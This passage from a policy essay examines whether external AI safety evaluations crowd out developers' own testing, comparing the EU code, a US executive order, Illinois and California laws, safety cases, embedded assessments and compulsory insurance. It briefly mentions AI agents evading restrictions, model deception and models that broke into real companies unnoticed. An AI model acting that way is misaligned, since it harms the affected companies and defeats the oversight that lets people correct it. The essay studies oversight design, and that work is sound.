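| Repeat failures | Partly | Developer and outsiders | What became of earlier findings, who checked the repairs and who found any that returned |
| An outsider withdraws | Sometimes the date, not the response | Developer | Its own testing in that area, month by month, before and after |

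System cards give some idea of how testing changes. In the card for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it was including tests designed for users under 18 for the first time. An addition like that is easy to see, but a test that disappears from a card is harder to interpret, because the company may have stopped running it or only stopped reporting it.

The public usually has too little detail to recognize repeat failures. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood review, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. Someone reading the summary of a later review may not be able to tell whether a flaw is new. The evaluators could disclose repeats without describing the flaws, for example by reporting that two of five findings had appeared before.

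Embedded evaluators are best placed to collect the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors see how a company allocates its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. It recommends this for judging safety in general, but the same information would show whether managers had cut a test because an outsider was going to run it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's practices. If METR asked for staff-days and test dates, it could probably publish at least the trend.

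OpenAI's arrangements, which it announced in November, are less suitable. In many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which of its staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages. Those messages are more likely than a safety report to show staff skipping a test because AISI is doing it.

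OpenAI said assessors can ask to talk to other employees. But Mowshowitz reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Without OpenAI's confirmation, an engineer's account of why the team dropped a test would often be hard to establish.

Evaluators also need permission to publish comparisons. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners asked companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from those of company employees. That would reveal disagreements, but not cases where a developer and an outsider both conclude that a model is safe after finding different flaws. The three overlap counts would reveal those cases, and evaluators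 could include them in the detailed public reports that Charnock and colleagues want them to publish at least every quarter. Evaluators should do the counting from the developer's sealed record, because a developer that counted its own overlaps could raise its apparent detection rate by claiming to have found the outsider's flaws first.

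## Which rules keep developers testing their own models?

A law can require outside testing and still leave a developer free to cut its own. The developer's incentive to do so depends largely on five features of the rules: whether they set a minimum for internal testing, whether the outside tester sees how much testing the developer did, who picks and pays the tester, what happens after a bad result, and whether passing reduces the developer's legal liability.

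### The rules in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to test their own models and also to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. They report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office. The code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations gives officials a rough measure of effort, though a company could spend those days on weak tests.

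In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for government tests of one danger, hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests, according to the text in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also rules out compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that this excludes the "FDA for AI" that some officials had described, modelled on the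 agency that approves medicines.

In theory, this order gives developers more reason to cut their own tests than the other American rules do, because the government measures something developers can also measure, and they can ask for its verdict while the model is still in development. Secrecy limits this effect, since a company that learns only that its model is dangerously good at hacking still needs its own tests to find out what to fix. The agencies' tests can better replace the company's if the agencies share more detail.

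The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors. A developer that had dropped its own hacking tests could not catch those errors either. In September, 28 organisations signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which asked President Trump to publish the standards and structure of the voluntary framework. Publishing them would also show whether the government asks developers for their own test results.

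The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026 as SB 315, subjects the developer's conduct to much closer scrutiny. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days and sends a copy to the state's attorney general.

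However, the developer decides how much testing its framework promises. An auditor could not fault a company for dropping hacking tests that its framework never mentioned, and Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks are worded too loosely to commit a company to anything specific. A company that had clearly promised such tests, but now wanted to leave them to the NSA, could either break its framework and risk a bad audit, or change the framework and publish a justification within 30 days. The Illinois law therefore makes some crowding out public without forbidding it.

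California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks. It also creates a way to report serious incidents and protects employees who raise concerns (Nolan, 2025). Neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The accord that six company heads signed at the White House in September 2026 includes both monitoring by the company and an outside auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary.

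### Does California's SB 813 contain a safe harbour?

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, without the safe harbour that an earlier version contained. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the earlier version created a "rebuttable presumption" that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model at the time of an injury, so the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

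Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A jury can consider the audit and still find the company liable. The clause mentions only that an audit took place, not its result, so even a company with a poor audit might try to use it in its defence.

The audit may still reduce L, the amount a developer expects to lose in court, but nobody will know by how much until courts have decided some cases. In the earlier example, the public still gained from an outside test as long as L fell from 10 to no lower than 6. A clause that only lets juries consider an audit seems unlikely to reduce L by more than that, although there is no conclusive evidence.

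SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks, but it does not require any developer to hire an auditor. AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The signed version of SB 813 leaves more to the agency than a June draft, which provided for more direct scrutiny of developers' own work. Under that draft, a state commission would have written standards covering whether a developer had adopted and followed suitable internal safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026).

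Legislators elsewhere are trying similar ideas. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme in which certification by a private verifier would help a company in court without fully shielding it, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. Only the version of SB 813 with the liability shield failed, although AI Frontiers describes the bill itself as having failed.

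### Safety cases

Three proposals would change who has to prove what, what outsiders examine, or who pays for a mistake. The first is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs.

Suppose a developer must argue that a model it wants to release will not cause a serious cyberattack. It could argue, using hacking tests as evidence, that the model is too weak to carry one out. That argument would not work for a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, so the developer would have to show that its safeguards block dangerous requests, that attackers cannot get around them, and that its monitors would catch an attack in time. An outside reviewer then challenges each step, and might object that the red-teamers had only two days, or that they tested the safeguards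 on single questions but not on long conversations.

This design makes it hard for developers to leave the testing to outsiders, because a missing test is much easier to notice than a hidden flaw. In the earlier calculations, a model had a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, an outsider found half of the flaws the developer missed, and the developer lost 15 if an outsider exposed a flaw. A developer that skipped its tests therefore expected to lose 0.2 × 0.5 × 15 = 1.5. Now suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of noticing that the safety case lacks the test, and the developer loses the same 15 if the reviewer rejects it. The developer's expected loss is then 0.8 × 15 = 12, whether or not the model has a flaw.

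The calculation assumes that rejection delays the release. If the developer can publish the criticism and launch anyway, it loses much less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that government should be able to block models that fail mandatory third-party tests in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated AI research. Anthropic's accompanying proposed law resembles the review of a safety case. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, independent evaluators would judge how rigorous a developer's risk report was and state publicly where they disagreed with its conclusions.

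Safety cases can also fail because people who have to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official inquiry found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring developers to list the attacks they tried and the results that counted against their conclusion.

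### Embedded assessments

Embedded evaluators examine the developer's practices as well as its models. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with three areas. They would check whether the company's monitoring of its internal AI agents covers important activity, and whether staff review the alarms. They would also test whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and look for deception and similar behaviour in models throughout development.

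The check on alarms directly measures part of the developer's own scrutiny. For about three months, nobody at Anthropic noticed that its models had broken into real companies. An evaluator who asked during that time to see the latest reviews of test records might have found that there were none.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents. A company would have to give a specific reason for refusing an evaluator's request. It could redact sensitive details from a report but not findings it merely disliked. A named senior employee would have to answer for the company's response. Unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body, and the most serious would eventually go to government.

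Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept on-site inspection. One risk for an AI developer is that inspectors learn trade secrets. The developer can reduce this risk by vetting inspectors, supervising their work and limiting when they may join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that an assessment takes time and "may slow or displace other work", which could include the developer's own testing.

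Continuous assessment could also crowd out a company's own testing. An evaluator who attacks a company's monitors every week does much the same job as its red team, so managers might decide they need fewer red-teamers. Repeated visits by the same capable evaluators would also build a record of accurate results, and in some of the laboratory experiments such a record led people to relax. Evaluators could guard against this by reviewing the company's tests first, then running their own mainly to find what those tests missed.

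### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers argues that verifiers chosen and paid by developers have a financial reason to be lenient, since leniency may win them more customers. It proposes that the law instead require developers to carry liability insurance, because a lenient insurer has to pay when something goes wrong.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the property damage threshold above which Illinois counts a risk as catastrophic. Suppose also that extra internal testing would cost $6 million a year and cut the chance to 1%, reducing expected damage by $10 million a year. If the developer skips that testing, an insurer that wrongly believes the chance is 1% and charges $12 million a year can expect to lose $8 million a year. The insurer therefore has good reason to find out how much testing the developer does.

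| Developer's situation | What extra testing saves it each year | Does it pay $6 million to test? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, could pay the full $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, would go bankrupt after paying $300 million | $3 million | No |
| Insured, premium depends on its testing | $10 million | Yes |
| Insured, premium does not depend on its testing | Nothing | No |

Insurance gives the poorer company a new reason to test, but only if the insurer can see the testing and adjusts the premium for it. If the insurer can't see it, insurance removes the richer company's reason to test. Economists call this moral hazard, and it would make crowding out worse than it would be without insurance.

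Insurers would also have trouble setting premiums, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. An insurer whose losses are capped at $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. The design therefore suits large accidents better than the worst dangers that governments test for. A cautious insurer might also save money by relying on AISI's results, in which case the insurer would be free-riding instead of the developer.

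### Which features have evidence behind them?

The table compares the existing arrangements with the three designs.

| Arrangement | Minimum for internal testing? | Does the outsider see the developer's effort? | Who picks and pays the outsider? | What follows from a bad result? | Does passing reduce liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Duty to evaluate, with a guideline on time | Partly, through reports to the AI Office | Developer picks | Developer must deal with the risk | No |
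| Executive Order 14409 | No | Not required | Government does the tests | Government may get early access | No |
| White House accord | Pledge to monitor capabilities | Unclear | Company, it appears | No legal penalty | No |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's framework promises | No annual audit | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only what the developer's framework promises | Largely | Developer, but pay cannot depend on the result | Published report, copied to the attorney general | Not under the audit rules |
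| California SB 813 | No | Depends on the audit | Developer, but pay cannot depend on the result | No set penalty | Not automatically |
| Safety case | Enough evidence for each claim | Yes | Depends on the law | No release, if the law says so | Depends on the law |
| Embedded assessment | No | Yes | Developer invites evaluators | Goes to the board, then perhaps government | Not part of the proposal |
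| Compulsory insurance | Insurer could set one | If the insurer insists | Insurer pays for its own checks | Higher premium or no cover | No |

The best evidence concerns who picks and pays the outside auditor. It comes from the randomised experiment in Gujarat, where auditors became far more honest and plants polluted less. Illinois and California forbid payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses whom to hire next year, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to please it. The Gujarat experiment went much further. It took that choice away from the plants and changed several other rules at the same time, so its results don't show how much a ban on result-based pay would achieve alone.

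The Gujarat experiment and California's random workplace inspections are also good evidence that outside checks make companies safer when bad results have consequences, but much weaker evidence that they make companies test more.

The evidence on whether outside testers should see how much effort the developer put in is weaker. It comes from two studies. In Cymek's, the first inspectors made extra effort, but this may have been due to chance. In Short and Toffel's, regulators did not choose at random which factories to watch closely.

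The case for a minimum of internal testing is almost entirely theoretical. A minimum of 80 staff-days would stop a company from cutting its testing to 60, but it might also encourage a company that does 120 to stop at 80. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment on imposed minimums gives that worry some support. The argument against large safe harbours is theoretical too. The closest evidence is the EPA's policy of lowering fines for companies that report their own violations, which mostly uncovered minor violations.

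### Box-ticking and dependence

Critics fear that required audits will become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Illinois audit could also become a formality, because a company that writes a vague framework can easily comply with that framework. Its staff might then spend weeks preparing documents for the auditor instead of testing.

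Supporters of audits can reply that the auditor should check whether the paperwork is true. An auditor could rerun a few of the developer's tests without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This would probably require a stronger rule than the Illinois law, which gives auditors access to materials but does not clearly entitle them to run tests on a model.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that organisations often can't get full access to developers' models without a relationship with them. Others point to staff who move between developers and evaluators. Defenders of this hiring answer that few people understand these systems and that financial regulators also hire from the industry they oversee. That explains why staff move, but they still have an incentive to stay on good terms with a future employer.

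Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models for the government. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. But they work for the defence department and might hesitate to criticise its tests.

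### Scarce experts

If two teams run the same hacking test, one of them could be testing for something else instead. Skilled testers are scarce, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Outside testing could also shrink a developer's own team if AISI or METR hired its red-teamers and the developer could not replace them. This would be crowding out even though nobody at the company had decided to rely on outsiders.

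Recent laws try to avoid duplication. Under SB 813, the state agency must accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements, where practicable. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal regime instead of its own if the federal regime requires independent audits that are at least as strict. This saves experts' time, but one mistaken audit could then satisfy several governments.

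An evaluator has to repeat some of the developer's tests, because otherwise there would be no overlapping findings with which to judge how good those tests are. An evaluator with 20 days could spend just four of them repeating tests chosen at random and the other 16 on dangers the developer had neglected. If the developer did not know which tests the evaluator would repeat, it would have a reason to do all of them carefully.

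### Do evaluations displace binding law?

Some campaigners for strict limits on AI think that evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that test results achieve little unless a law compels developers to act on them, and that testing has taken money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for such a law. They also object that voluntary testing leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. If evaluators avoid talking about the worst risks for fear of losing access, officials may take their silence as reassurance.

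One reply is that legislators can hardly require tests nobody knows how to run. American drug law also developed in stages. Congress first required manufacturers to prove that new medicines were safe, and in 1962 it also required them to prove that the medicines worked. Evaluators may be doing similar groundwork for AI. Anthropic argued in 2024 that developers and governments should try out third-party testing before settling on legal standards, and by 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding standards. Illinois has made annual audits compulsory, so voluntary testing has not prevented all binding law.

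But Amodei's stated reason was that the dangers had become clear, and he might have reached the same view if METR and AISI had never existed. The federal order also fits the campaigners' account, since it offers voluntary tests and rules out compulsory clearance in the same section. A month before Trump signed it, Hatheway warned that reviewing models without consequences would not be meaningful oversight. It is as hard to establish whether legislators would have passed stronger laws without voluntary testing as it is to establish how much a developer would have tested without AISI.

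The campaigners' objection about the burden of proof applies much more to some rules than to others. If the law barred a release until outside evaluators had tried and failed to refute the developer's safety case, the developer would have to prove its claims, and the evaluators' work would help enforce a binding rule.
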